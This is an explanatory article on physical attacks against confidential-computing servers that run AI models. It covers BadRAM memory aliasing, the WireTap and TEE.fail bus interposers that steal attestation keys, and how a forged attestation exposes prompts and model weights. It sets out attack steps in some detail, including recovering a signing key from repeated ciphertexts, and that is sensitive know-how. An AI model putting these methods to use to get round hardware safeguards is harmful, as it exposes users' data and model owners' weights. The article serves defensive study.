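# Physical Access to Servers That Have No Remote Login

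## Servers without remote login and the people who still handle them

In computer security, physical access means being able to touch a machine. In a data center, everyone who installs, repairs, moves or discards servers has it. Physical access has become more important because cloud companies have removed remote login from some servers that run AI models and other sensitive workloads, meaning nobody can open a command session on the running server over the network. The companies that build these servers want to promise that nobody, including their own administrators, can read what the machine is working on. But the machines still fail and wear out, so people still have to go and open them.

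### What an administrator gives up

An administrator of an ordinary Linux server usually connects to it with SSH, a tool that opens a command line, or shell, on a remote machine. In a security document updated in June 2026, Google says someone with this access could alter a running task, steal credentials, or use those credentials to keep access to the company's systems. The access reaches further on a server that hosts virtual machines (software computers that share one physical one), because the hypervisor, the software that runs them, can ordinarily read and write all of their memory. On an AI server, that memory can include users' prompts and the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model.

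Administrators can cause harm by accident. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's 2024 description of the servers behind its AI features, gives the example of an administrator who backs up data from a live server during an outage and copies users' personal data along with it. It adds that ransomware groups target administrators' credentials for the access they provide.

Google responded by heavily restricting remote login. Most of its staff no longer have shell access to production machines. They work through narrow interfaces built for one task, or through proxies that check each command and can require a colleague's approval. A few teams that look after low-level infrastructure keep shell access, also subject to approval. One person may log in alone only when Google has locked itself out of its own systems, using keys that otherwise stay offline on tamper-resistant hardware.

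Other operators have removed shell access. AWS provides no way for any person or system to log in to Nitro, the system beneath Amazon's EC2 cloud servers. Its operators do maintenance through a limited set of logged interfaces that give no access to customer data. Apple built its Private Cloud Compute servers without a remote shell or interactive debugging tools, and each server runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for that specific machine. Meta prohibits remote shell access to the protected virtual machines that read messages for Private Processing, which applies AI to WhatsApp messages, even from the server that hosts them.

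The AWS and Apple bans cover the host, meaning the physical server and the lowest layer of software that runs it. Meta's ban covers the virtual machine running on the host, and Meta includes insiders with physical or remote access to the host in its list of threats.

Removing the shell would achieve little if someone could put it back, so these systems also control which software can start. At each stage of start-up, the machine checks the next piece of software before running it, beginning from a chip that an attacker cannot easily rewrite. AWS says that Nitro hardware blocks all writes to the storage that holds the firmware. On Apple's servers, the list of permitted code cannot change while the machine runs, so nobody can load a debugger later. Operators can still cut the power, restart the machine, read a fixed set of metrics and ship a new signed release, but they cannot run improvised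 commands. AWS acknowledges that, as a result, its operators sometimes cannot debug a subtle fault in place and have to reproduce it with the customer on separate, non-production hardware.

None of this rules out a flaw in the signed software or a corrupt insider in the signing process, but those are software problems that exist whether or not anyone enters the building.

### Who still touches the machines

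A technician here means anyone authorized to handle the hardware, whether an employee, a contractor, a repair vendor or a staff member at a colocation site, where one company's servers stand in another company's building. AWS limits data-center access to employees and contractors with a business need and has staff escort all visitors, according to its *Nitro System security in context*. Google keeps some of its servers in third-party data centers, where it runs its own cameras, metal detectors and biometric checks in addition to the building operator's.

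People other than authorized staff might also get physical access to the hardware. Meta counts suppliers with access to components among its possible attackers. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on server memory, adds tampering while the hardware is in transit and access compelled by law enforcement or a government.

What such a person can do falls into four kinds of contact.

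| Kind of contact | Example | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a device | An interposer, a small circuit board between a component and its socket | Signals passing between the two |
| Replacing a part | A different memory module | Data that the processor sends to the part |
| Using a local port | A keyboard and screen, or a maintenance connector | A command session, if the software offers one |
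| Removing a part or a whole server | A drive on its way to disposal | Whatever the hardware still holds |

The no-login design helps most against attacks through local ports. Apple left out every shell, "remote or otherwise," so plugging a keyboard into one of its servers doesn't give access to a command line. Hardware removal is an old problem with fairly mature defenses. Google tracks each drive throughout its life, requires two independent checks that a retired drive has been wiped, and shreds any drive that fails. Apple's servers generate new random encryption keys for their data volume at every restart and never save the old ones, so a stolen disk is nearly useless as a source of user data. Added devices and swapped parts are harder to deal with, because the server keeps running and may look healthy.

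### Where weights and prompts sit

The model's weights usually start on a drive or on storage elsewhere in the network, where encryption is routine. To run the model, the host loads them into its memory modules, the removable sticks of working memory beside the processor, and sends them over a connection called PCIe to the GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic. Each GPU keeps its share of the weights in memory inside its own package. A prompt arrives encrypted over the network, and the processor decrypts it before it takes a similar route to the GPUs. The prompt does not have to be written to a drive, and Meta's Private Processing does not write messages to disk.

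Protection varies along this route. When an operator turns on confidential computing, NVIDIA's name for its protected mode, the driver moves data across PCIe through an encrypted buffer in ordinary system memory, and encrypts and signs the commands too. Protection on NVLink, the connection between GPUs, depends on the GPU generation. For servers with eight H100 or H200 GPUs, NVIDIA offers a faster mode that leaves NVLink unencrypted. On the newer Blackwell servers, NVIDIA encrypts NVLink across up to eight GPUs. In *Confidential AI Solutions*, it promises a single protected domain for a whole Vera Rubin rack, including its 72 GPUs, 36 processors and the links among them. Servers with more than one main processor also have an exposed link between those processors. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025) describes how Intel encrypts protected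 traffic on that link and leaves the rest unencrypted.

The weights and prompts are unencrypted inside the GPU package, even in the protected mode. NVIDIA relies on the package as the barrier, since reading memory there would require getting probes inside a finished chip assembly. Memory modules have no such barrier, because they are removable, sit in standard sockets, and send and receive every byte through connectors that a person can reach. The published attacks of 2024 to 2026 focus on these modules.

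### What memory encryption does, and what it leaves out

Processor makers protect the modules with memory encryption. The processor encrypts everything it writes to them and decrypts it when reading it back, so the data is readable only inside the processor package. Someone who removes a module and reads it elsewhere gets only encrypted data.

Confidentiality, which prevents an intruder from reading data, is only one of the properties a memory system might have. Suppose a program keeps a customer's bank balance in encrypted memory. With confidentiality alone, an intruder cannot read the balance but can still alter the encrypted bytes, and the program will use whatever meaningless value they decrypt to. Integrity guarantees that the processor detects the alteration. Intel's stronger mode provides a form of integrity by storing a short check value beside each 64-byte line of data.

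Freshness is the guarantee that a read returns the latest value written. Without it, if a balance was 500 yesterday and is 20 today, an intruder can put back yesterday's scrambled bytes and their check value, and the program will read 500. The check does not catch this because the old check value is correct for the old data. De Meulemeester and colleagues compare memory without freshness to a locked notebook without page numbers or dates.

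Vendors' claims about these properties depend on the type of attacker. Intel (2026) rates its memory protection as complete for confidentiality, integrity and freshness against hostile software. Against a physical attacker, it rates confidentiality as partial and freshness as absent, while integrity is absent in the basic mode and partial in the stronger one. With AMD's SEV-SNP, a comparable technology, the processor checks a table of which virtual machine owns each page of memory. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) show in *AMD SEV-SNP* how this stops a hypervisor from restoring old data. However, the table governs only requests that pass through the processor, so a device wired to the memory module bypasses it.

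Intel rates confidentiality as "partial" because its encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext as long as the key stays the same. If a program stores a yes or a no in a block of its own, an observer of the encrypted memory sees only two patterns and can tell when the answer changes. An observer who learns which pattern means yes can read all the later answers. Intel describes this as building a dictionary for each 16-byte block, and says that its encryption works best when an attacker sees the ciphertext only once, as when someone copies the contents of memory after a forced restart. Someone who can watch for an hour is much better placed to build such a dictionary. Intel's earlier design for PCs provided integrity and freshness against hardware attacks, and Johnson and colleagues explain that the company gave up these protections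 on large servers to save memory and improve speed.

Memory encryption is part of a trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor feature that protects a program's memory from the rest of the machine and from the machine's operator. A confidential virtual machine runs entirely inside a TEE, such as AMD SEV-SNP or Intel TDX. If a hospital rented one to analyze patient records, a cloud administrator who copied its memory would get ciphertext.

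The hospital still needs to know that its records are going to such a machine and not to an imitation. It can check this through attestation, a signed statement from the hardware that describes the hardware and the software it started. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, explains that the user traces the signature back to the processor's maker, then compares the contents with what the user expected. Before a phone sends anything to WhatsApp's Private Processing, WhatsApp automatically checks the server's attestation against a third-party log of acceptable software. These checks depend on the attestation key, the secret that signs the statements. Anyone with a copy of the key can sign a statement about a protected machine that does not exist.

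### Why the threat counts as residual

Removing remote login prevents an attacker from using one stolen password to open thousands of machines overnight, but it leaves a residual risk from people who can physically handle the servers. They have to work on one server at a time, and someone has to be in the room. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for tying attestation to known operators, notes that an interposer attack is impossible for someone who cannot reach the machine, so servers in tightly guarded buildings resist it better. Apple also limits each server to decrypting a small portion of incoming requests and keeps attackers from steering a chosen user's requests to a server they have compromised.

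That reasoning holds well for prompts but less well for weights, because every installation that serves a model needs a full copy, and a thief needs only one. It can fail altogether for attestation keys. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extracted a key from a single machine with an Intel processor and could then use it on any processor to sign forged statements, including statements about workloads that ran with no protection. How widely one such key can be used for forgery depends on whether the people checking statements also check which machine each one came from.

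So the number of servers an attacker touches is a poor guide to the damage. It is more useful to ask whether each attack also needs control of the host's software, and whether a host without login would prevent that. Attacks often do need it. Chuang and colleagues modified the operating system to steer the data they wanted onto the memory module they were watching. De Meulemeester and colleagues needed one brief visit to install their device, and after that worked entirely through software they controlled. A technician who fits the same device to a host with no shell and only signed software still lacks control of the software, unless a software flaw or an accomplice provides it.

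An attacker who buys an ordinary server with the same processor, however, controls all of its software from the first day. If the attacker wants a key that other people's systems will accept, the lack of remote login on servers in someone else's data center is no obstacle.

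## Swapped parts: the BadRAM memory module and other replaced components

A server without remote login still needs new parts. When a memory module fails, a technician replaces it, and the server sets itself up using information stored on the new module. BadRAM, an attack published in December 2024 by researchers from Leuven, Lübeck and Birmingham, starts by falsifying that information. The attack requires about $10 of equipment and broke the main protections of AMD's SEV-SNP.

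### A module that reports the wrong size

Each memory module carries a small chip that records its capacity, speed and serial number. When a server starts, its boot firmware (the first software to run, often called the BIOS) reads this record and configures the processor to match. The firmware cannot verify that the record is genuine. In *BadRAM*, De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues (2025) changed the record so that a module appeared to have twice its real capacity.

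Suppose a memory module has eight locations, numbered 0 to 7, but its chip reports sixteen. When the processor requests location 11 (1011 in binary), the module ignores the leading 1 because it has wiring for only three binary digits, and it returns the contents of location 3 (011). Addresses 3 and 11 now refer to the same location, which is called memory aliasing, but the processor treats them as unrelated.

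Aliasing defeats protections that work by address. If a confidential virtual machine owns location 3, the processor blocks the hypervisor from writing there. But address 11, an alias of location 3, looks like the hypervisor's own memory, so the processor allows the write and the data lands in location 3.

*Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures* (Wilke, 2025), a doctoral thesis that reprints the BadRAM paper, describes what the attack requires. The attacker needs brief, one-time access to the memory module and administrator-level control of the host's software. The attack adds no device to the server and leaves no physical trace. A cloud employee or someone in the supply chain could tamper with the module, and the rest of the attack happens remotely.

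Industry rules require module makers to lock the part of the chip that records the module's size, but also to let anyone holding the module undo the lock. Wilke and his co-authors checked 24 current modules and found locks on every server module, but none on two desktop modules from Corsair. Without the lock, software alone might be able to change the recorded size.

### What aliasing gave the researchers

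The team attacked a server with a third-generation AMD EPYC processor and one altered memory module. Host software could already read the ciphertext of a confidential virtual machine's memory, but SEV-SNP was supposed to stop it from writing there. Aliasing restored the ability to write. The researchers could corrupt the data, so that it decrypted to random values, or put back older ciphertext at the same address. The virtual machine could not detect either change.

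They could also edit the table where the processor records who owns each page of memory, because AMD stores it unencrypted. By changing its entries, they swapped two of a virtual machine's protected pages without being detected. SEV-SNP introduced the table to prevent such swaps, which earlier attackers had used to make a program inside the virtual machine decrypt the machine's memory for them.

The most serious result was a false attestation. While a confidential virtual machine is starting, a security processor inside the AMD chip computes a fingerprint of its initial software, which later goes into the signed statement. Until the launch ends, the fingerprint sits encrypted in ordinary memory. The researchers launched the customer's genuine software once and copied the encrypted fingerprint. They then launched a version with a back door and replaced its fingerprint with the copy. The copy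 was still valid because the security processor encrypts these records for all virtual machines with one key, which changes only when the server restarts. The processor therefore signed a statement describing the genuine software while the version with the back door was running.

Customers typically rely on that statement to decide when to send the key to their encrypted disk. In the test, the check passed, the back door captured the key, and the attackers could read and change everything on the disk. The back door was in a small start-up environment that the customer could no longer inspect once the main system was running.

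No secret key left the processor in this attack, so the forgery works only on the server with the altered module.

### Which processors it affected

The flaw applies to third- and fourth-generation EPYC processors, according to AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*, a bulletin from December 2024 that rates it as medium severity. Intel's products did better:

| Technology | What the BadRAM team found |
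|---|---|
| AMD SEV-SNP | Software could alter and replay encrypted memory and forge the launch fingerprint |
| Intel's older SGX for PCs | The processor caught altered and replayed data, but the attacker could see which 64-byte lines a program wrote |
| Intel's newer SGX for servers | Reads through an alias returned zeros; with aliases inside the protected area, the server did not start |
| Intel TDX | The server started, but TDX would not |
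| Arm CCA | No hardware to test; the design documents suggest that it needs a check for aliases |

The leak in the older SGX is modest, but getting it used to be expensive. The one earlier study that observed a program's memory accesses this way needed $170,000 of equipment.

A technician who installs an altered module in a server with no login still lacks the software control that the attack requires. The server would probably malfunction, because its operating system could accidentally overwrite data by using the nonexistent half of the memory. The researchers had to keep the operating system away from that half to prevent this.

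Later work has lowered these requirements on other kinds of machine. In August 2026, Collins, Chothia and colleagues created aliases on Windows 11 computers using software alone (*Download More RAM*). Corsair, G.Skill and ADATA each sell at least one line of consumer modules with the chip unprotected, according to the University of Birmingham's *Attackers can bypass Microsoft's flagship Windows security defences without physical access* (2026). Henes, Bowden and colleagues exploited aliasing on Arm processors from an ordinary program with no access to the operating system's core (*DisARMed*, 2026). Neither result is about locked server modules, but server buyers have good reason to follow AMD's advice and insist on locked modules.

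### The test at startup and its limits

AMD does not intend SEV-SNP to stop invasive physical attacks, but it fixed this one because the attack was cheap and the remedy relatively easy. Its updated firmware tests the memory each time the server starts. Wilke and his co-authors describe an efficient test that writes a random value to one address, then reads a second address that differs from the first in a single binary digit. If the same value comes back, the module is ignoring that digit. The test runs once for each digit, so it doesn't have to check every memory location in a large server.

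The test works against a falsified size record because it doesn't use the record. The module has wiring for the same number of digits whatever the chip reports, so it will fail the test on every start.

AMD's fix also adds a bit to the attestation statement that is set only if the test has finished since the last restart and found no aliases, so a customer can refuse to send data to a server if the bit is not set. Getting the firmware onto servers takes time because it has to pass through BIOS vendors, server makers and cloud providers, and each machine must then restart.

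Intel also uses a start-up test, run by a trusted module that does not depend on the BIOS, and adds a safeguard that operates on every memory access. Johnson and colleagues explain that the processor marks each line of memory that a protected program writes, using spare bits meant for error correction. Ordinary software that reads a marked line gets a fixed value. If a protected program reads one of its own lines and the mark is missing, the processor treats this as an attack.

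The start-up test is weaker against hardware that can change its behavior. The 2025 BadRAM paper by De Meulemeester and colleagues raises this possibility and cites a 2016 prototype for older DDR3 memory that could redirect accesses to protected regions. Encryption with full integrity and freshness, as in Intel's older SGX, would close almost all of the gap without a start-up test, but that design protected at most 256 MB of memory and caused a slowdown of up to 14%.

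### Other parts a technician may replace

Memory is only one of the parts that a technician may legitimately change. Each of the others has its own standard check.

| Part | What a malicious replacement could gain | Standard check |
|---|---|---|
| Storage drive | A chance to supply altered software or data | Drive encryption, with verified boot for system software |
| Boot firmware chip | Control over everything that starts after it | Verified boot that begins in the processor |
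| Management controller | Power control, a remote console, a way to rewrite boot firmware | Signed controller firmware and a block on firmware writes |
| Network or expansion card | Direct access to the host's memory | Limits on device memory access, and device attestation |
| Separate security chip | A false record of which software started | Attestation against the original chip's registered key |

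Encrypting a storage drive protects against tampering as well as theft, because nobody can write meaningful data without the key. The protection depends on how securely the key is released. SEV-SNP does not protect a virtual machine's disk, so customers add Linux's own encryption, and the BadRAM attackers got past it by stealing the key. Wilke also reports a weakness in LUKS2, the usual format for encrypted Linux disks, that could let an attacker trick Linux into using a decryption method that leaks the key through the processor's cache. The attacker would also need software running on the host to watch the cache, so a doctored drive alone would not be enough.

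The **boot firmware chip** holds the BIOS and, on AMD servers, firmware for the security processor. Under verified boot, the processor checks a signature before running any of this firmware. AMD's version, Platform Secure Boot, permanently ties a processor to one server maker's signing key. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) reports that most motherboard makers leave it unconfigured.

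Even when configured, it did not stop their attack on third-generation EPYC processors. They loaded altered firmware that exploited a flaw in the processor's built-in start-up code, which AMD cannot change after manufacture. Their code then ran on the security processor while the server started normally.

From there they extracted the secret from which the processor derives its attestation keys. Each firmware version has its own key. AMD used a one-way function so that newer firmware can compute the keys of older versions, but a break-in on old firmware does not expose the keys of newer ones. With that secret, Shen and Qin could compute the key for any version, including versions that AMD had not released, and use it to forge statements. A forged statement could presumably also include the bit showing that the BadRAM test had passed.

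After receiving a report of the extraction method in April 2026, AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. Fourth- and fifth-generation processors have an extra check that blocks the firmware trick. Owners of affected machines who do not use SEV-SNP can fix the problem by rewriting the chip with an official image.

The management controller is a small computer on the motherboard that stays on when the server is off, so that staff can restart the machine or update its firmware from elsewhere. It has its own network connection, which an operator has to restrict separately because removing SSH from the host doesn't affect it. Shen and Qin used the controller to rewrite the boot firmware without opening the case, an alternative to replacing the chip by hand. The controller may also provide access to the power supply. The BadRAM paper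 cites PMFault, a 2023 attack that used a server's management interfaces to disturb the processor's voltage and cause errors inside an Intel TEE. Signature checks on the controller's own firmware catch a crude replacement, and a hardware block on firmware writes, like the one on AWS's Nitro machines, protects the boot firmware.

**Network or expansion card.** Cards can read and write the host's memory without going through software on the main processor. A unit called the IOMMU limits each card to the regions that the operating system assigns to it. In 2019 researchers from Cambridge and other institutions tested this defense in the Thunderclap project, using a device that behaved like a working network card. The device compromised macOS, FreeBSD and Linux computers that had the IOMMU switched on, partly because the operating systems kept sensitive data in regions they had opened to the card.

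TEEs are stricter and keep cards out of protected memory, so data must pass through a shared buffer, such as the encrypted one NVIDIA's driver uses. Device attestation distinguishes a genuine card from a counterfeit, because only the genuine card can sign a statement with a key its maker installed. AMD's processors after the third EPYC generation add Trusted I/O, which lets a virtual machine give an attested device access to its protected memory.

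**Separate security chip.** Many servers have a Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, which records the software that ran at startup and can withhold keys if the record doesn't match what was expected. A replacement could hold a false record, but it would not have the original's keys, so data locked to the old chip would stay locked. An operator who had registered the old chip's identity would also notice the change. Some processors run the TPM's functions in their own firmware, so there is no separate chip to swap. Shen and Qin note that this does not rule out a physical attack, because researchers have compromised such a TPM on consumer AMD processors by disturbing the supply voltage at a precise moment.

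### What a check at startup is worth

These checks operate at different times. Drive encryption and memory limits apply to every read and write, so they still restrict a card that turns malicious after startup. AMD's memory test and verified boot run once, as the server starts, so a pass is good evidence only about properties that cannot change afterwards, such as a module's wiring. A device with its own active circuitry can change its behavior later, and a server may run for months between restarts. Battering RAM, a $50 interposer, exploits this by passing every check at startup and turning malicious later, as The Hacker News (2025) reported.

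## Listening to the memory bus: WireTap and TEE.fail

An attacker can use a passive interposer to copy the signals passing between a memory module and its slot without changing them, while the server runs as usual. A start-up test for aliasing does not detect it, because every address still leads to its own location. In autumn 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University used passive interposers to steal the keys behind Intel's attestation. Their first attack, WireTap, worked on older servers with DDR4 memory. The second, TEE.fail, which they carried out with the firm Synkhronix, worked on current servers with DDR5. In both attacks, the researchers worked out what the processor had encrypted by recognizing ciphertext they had seen before, without breaking the memory encryption.

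### Recognizing data without decrypting it

The memory bus, the connection between a processor and its memory modules, carries addresses as well as data. Server processors encrypt the data but leave the addresses readable, so an observer can see which locations a program uses. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) describes an attack that uses those addresses. Programmers can defend against it by writing constant-time code, which takes the same time and uses the same addresses whatever the secret is. But such code still writes different data for different secrets, and deterministic encryption lets an observer see the difference.

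A simplified signature shows how. When a program signs a message with ECDSA, the method that Intel's attestation uses, it picks a secret number, uses it once and discards it. Most of the work is a long calculation with this number. Raising a public number to a secret power has the same structure and is easier to follow. If the public number is 5 and the secret is 54, the program has to compute 5⁵⁴.

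The program first stores 1, 5, 25 and 125, which are 5⁰, 5¹, 5² and 5³. It then writes 54 in binary, 110110, and works through it two digits at a time. For each pair, it raises the running result to the fourth power and multiplies it by the stored value for that pair. It copies each chosen value to the same working address in memory.

Only four values can appear in that location, so only four ciphertexts can appear there. For example, at this address 1 might encrypt to 9e, 5 to 41, 25 to c3 and 125 to 7b. An observer who has already watched the program handle known numbers has this list and can use it to follow the secret calculation.

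| Ciphertext on the bus | Value it stands for | Secret digits | Running result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7b | 125 | 11 | 5³ |
| 41 | 5 | 01 | (5³)⁴ × 5 = 5¹³ |
| c3 | 25 | 10 | (5¹³)⁴ × 25 = 5⁵⁴ |

The observer joins the digits to get 110110, which is 54. Even without the list, there are only 24 ways to match the patterns to the values, and the observer can test each one against the public result.

Anyone who learns the one-time number used in an ECDSA signature can calculate the permanent private key. The signature consists of two public numbers, r and s, where s = (z + r × d) / k. Here z is a fingerprint of the message, d is the private key and k is the one-time number. Rearranging gives d = (s × k − z) / r, and k is the only secret on the right-hand side. With k = 54 and the made-up values r = 15, s = 2 and z = 3, the private key is (108 − 3) / 15 = 7. Real signatures do this arithmetic with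 remainders after division by a very large prime, but the rearrangement is the same.

Chuang and colleagues did this with a real attestation key. They collected the ciphertexts of the entries in the signing program's table, then matched each value the program fetched to an entry. This gave them the one-time number piece by piece, and they needed to watch only one signature.

The method works only if the observer can guess what the data might be. A 16-byte block can hold about 3.4 × 10³⁸ different values, far too many to list. Intel describes WireTap's list as a dictionary of "low entropy data," meaning data with few likely values. This fits the method better than the description in Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025), which presents the list as a way to decrypt arbitrary data. A model's weights would probably make a poor target, since eight 16-bit weights fill a block and the same eight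 would rarely recur at one address. Text is more predictable, so prompts might leak more.

Intel's older SGX for PCs resisted this kind of attack because its encryption changed with every write, as *TEE Anchor* explains. In the example above, the number 5 would have produced a new pattern each time, making the observer's list useless. Programmers can imitate this behavior in software, for instance by mixing a fresh random number into each secret before storing it. Chuang and colleagues recommend software countermeasures but expect them to be expensive, according to The Hacker News (2025).

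### The two attacks

The team disclosed WireTap on September 30, 2025. It targets SGX, which protects individual programs, called enclaves, rather than whole virtual machines. The researchers put an interposer in a server with a third-generation Intel Xeon processor and recorded memory traffic at 1,333 million transfers per second, well below the 3,200 million such servers can reach. They built a dictionary by writing known values and recording the ciphertext that appeared on the bus, then used it to extract the key of the Quoting Enclave, Intel's program for signing attestation statements.

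TEE.fail followed on October 28. It targeted DDR5, the memory that servers with Intel TDX use, so it reached confidential virtual machines as well as enclaves. Chuang and colleagues tested fifth-generation Xeon processors and AMD's Zen 5 EPYC processors. Intel (2025) lists fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 as also covered by the research.

TEE.fail also extracted a more powerful key, the provisioning certification key. Each processor has one, certified by Intel, and uses it to certify the Quoting Enclave's key. An attacker who steals the Quoting Enclave's key can sign statements, but one who steals the provisioning certification key can also create and certify new signing keys without using an enclave. SGX and TDX both depend on the same provisioning key, so stealing it breaks attestation for both.

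| | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Hardware tested | Third-generation Intel Xeon | Fifth-generation Intel Xeon, AMD Zen 5 EPYC |
| Technologies broken | Intel SGX | Intel SGX, Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Cost | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Time to obtain an attestation key | Under 45 minutes | About 15 minutes |
| Main keys obtained | Quoting Enclave key | Provisioning certification key, a Secret Network node's key, OpenSSL signing keys |

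The times come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual. They presumably leave out the months of research before the first success.

Before these attacks, companies that relied on TEEs could argue that tapping a memory bus required a laboratory. Chuang and colleagues call the $170,000 figure from the 2019 study vastly overestimated. They built their own equipment from secondhand supplies and say that a computer hobbyist could do the same. They saved money partly by using outdated instruments not designed for the task. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that the DDR5 setups were bulky and worked only if the attacker slowed the memory bus, which made them easier to notice.

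AMD's Zen 5 processors introduced Ciphertext Hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's ciphertext, a method used in earlier software attacks. It doesn't stop the interposer, which reads the same ciphertext from the memory bus. With Ciphertext Hiding switched on, Chuang and colleagues extracted private signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, running inside a confidential virtual machine. They succeeded even though OpenSSL's signing code was fully constant-time. The keys belonged to the virtual machine's owner, and the researchers did not need AMD's attestation key to get them.

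AMD and Intel consider these attacks out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for a mitigation. Intel told the researchers that a microcode update, the usual way to fix a processor after sale, cannot change the memory encryption. Servers already in use will therefore stay exposed until their owners replace them with servers of a different design.

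### What a stolen attestation key can do

A stolen attestation key threatens even people who never used the server it came from. Suppose a company rents servers to run its model and keeps the weights encrypted. A company program releases the decryption key to any machine that presents a valid attestation statement listing the approved software. Someone with a stolen provisioning key can write and sign that statement on an ordinary computer, and the program will release the decryption key because the signature leads back to Intel, as a genuine one would.

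Intel's check on security updates doesn't catch these forgeries. It grades each processor by whether it has the latest fixes, and the top grade is called UpToDate. Chuang and colleagues took their key from a fully updated machine, so statements forged with it received that grade. Even a forged TDX statement with nonsensical software fingerprints passed verification as UpToDate. The grade reflects the versions of the processor's firmware and microcode, so a circuit board in a memory slot does not lower it.

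Each processor has its own key, but that does not limit the damage to one machine because, as Keysight explains, a verifier cannot tell a thief's signature from the genuine processor's. Canceling the stolen key would stop the forgeries, but someone would first have to discover the theft, and the attacker has no reason to reveal it.

The team tested the consequences on a non-production copy of BuilderNet, a system for assembling blocks of transactions on the Ethereum blockchain. BuilderNet handles millions of dollars each month and uses TDX so that participants don't have to trust whoever runs each server. The researchers showed that a dishonest operator could, without being detected, extract configuration secrets and profit from advance knowledge of other people's transactions, a practice called frontrunning.

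TEE.fail also attacked dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running ordinary software packages inside TDX. Every application that relies on dstack depends on TDX's attestation, so a forged statement broke the guarantees for all of them.

WireTap and TEE.fail took different routes to the shared secrets of Secret Network, a blockchain whose programs work on private data. Its validators, the computers that run the network, share one master key inside SGX enclaves. WireTap used a forged attestation statement to join the network's test version and obtain the shared seed. TEE.fail used the interposer to read a private key directly from the Secret enclave on one node, without attacking attestation, and used that key to get the master key. Securing Intel's attestation keys would therefore not have been enough to protect the network. One tapped server was sufficient in both cases because every node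 holds the same secret.

These networks were unusually easy targets because anyone with suitable hardware could join. Chuang and colleagues note that makers designed server TEEs for data centers and left physical security to the operator, while many blockchain projects adopted them to avoid trusting an operator. The WireTap team recommended that networks stop admitting arbitrary machines as trusted nodes. Phala (2025) responded that customers of its own cloud were safe and did not need to act, but conceded that attestation alone does not prove where a workload runs. The Hacker News reported in October 2025 that there was no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research.

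A large cloud company with guarded buildings is better protected than these networks, but its customers may not be. The *Physical integrity* essay notes that a statement from a TDX machine at Google carries no Google signature, so it looks the same as one from a machine in a basement. Google's guards therefore don't protect a customer who checks only Intel's signature if a machine elsewhere answers instead.

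### How the attack reaches GPU servers

For AI workloads on a confidential GPU server, the customer verifies both the processor's statement, which describes the virtual machine, and NVIDIA's, which describes the GPU. NVIDIA's statement looks much harder to forge than the processor's. The maker burns a unique identity key into each GPU, and Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) report in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that only one security engine in the GPU can use that key.

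Chuang and colleagues avoided the problem by forging the processor's statement and presenting a genuine GPU statement from a different computer as their own. Both checks passed. They demonstrated this on two applications that use dstack, and ran the workloads with no TEE protection. One application hosts Jupyter notebooks (documents that mix code and text), and the other is a front end for a language model.

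The borrowed statement worked because NVIDIA's protected mode depends on a confidential virtual machine. Software in that machine checks the GPU, agrees on encryption keys with it and confirms the setup to the customer, so a customer can't rely on a fake virtual machine's reports about the GPU. Gu and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University conclude that a compromised virtual machine effectively undermines the GPU's protection too.

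The researchers never read the GPU's memory, and a thief would not need to. A customer who trusted the two statements would send prompts to a machine whose owner could read them. A model's owner could lose the weights in the same way, by sending that machine the weights or the key that decrypts them.

The parts of a GPU server have different protections against someone with a probe.

| Place | Protection in NVIDIA's protected mode | What is left exposed |
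|---|---|---|
| Host memory modules | The processor's deterministic encryption | Repeated patterns and addresses |
| PCIe link to the GPU | Encryption that also detects changes | Some message metadata and timing |
| NVLink between GPUs | Encryption on Blackwell; on H100, it depends on the mode | Traffic in H100's faster mode |
| Memory inside the GPU package | Access control, with the data unencrypted | Signals that a probe inside the package could reach |

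The PCIe link would be a poor place for a WireTap-style attack. NVIDIA encrypts it with AES-GCM, which uses a different number for every message, so identical data should look different each time. The encryption adds little overhead because most of the work happens inside the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured about 10 gigabytes per second over the encrypted link to one B200 GPU, and well-configured model serving slowed by about 1 to 3%. The paper tested only speed and assumed the encryption was secure. Main memory has to move hundreds of gigabytes per second, and Keysight says this is why vendors chose a deterministic method with less overhead for it.

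Gu and colleagues examined security on a server with H100 GPUs. They found that the GPU and the driver establish 44 keys for the traffic between them and that the bulk data was encrypted. However, they could still read details of the message queues, such as the size and number of messages, and timing also revealed some information. They reported the findings to NVIDIA. These leaks are minor compared with a forged processor statement, but they could help an observer work out what kind of job is running.

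Published accounts disagree about whether the GPU's own memory is encrypted. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says that it is on the B100, a Blackwell model, but its researchers could not test one because no cloud company then offered it in protected mode. Asad and Grunseid also list GPU memory among the places where data stays encrypted. *CloakLM* (2026) says that on both Hopper (the H100's generation) and Blackwell, the memory holds weights as plaintext behind access controls, because encrypting it would slow every calculation. *CloakLM* is probably right, because its account agrees with NVIDIA's reliance on the chip package as a barrier and with Gu and colleagues' account of the H100.

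NVIDIA's threat model includes someone who rewrites the GPU's firmware or unplugs the card from the server, both of which a technician could do. It excludes someone who opens the package to probe the memory inside, which Gu and colleagues consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

### What the attackers controlled besides the memory slot

An interposer alone would have recorded mostly useless ciphertext. Intel requires at least eight memory modules to enable SGX or TDX. With DDR5, these provide 16 separate channels, and Chuang and colleagues had equipment that could monitor only one. They therefore had to work out how the processor spreads addresses across the modules before their modified operating system could put the right data on that channel.

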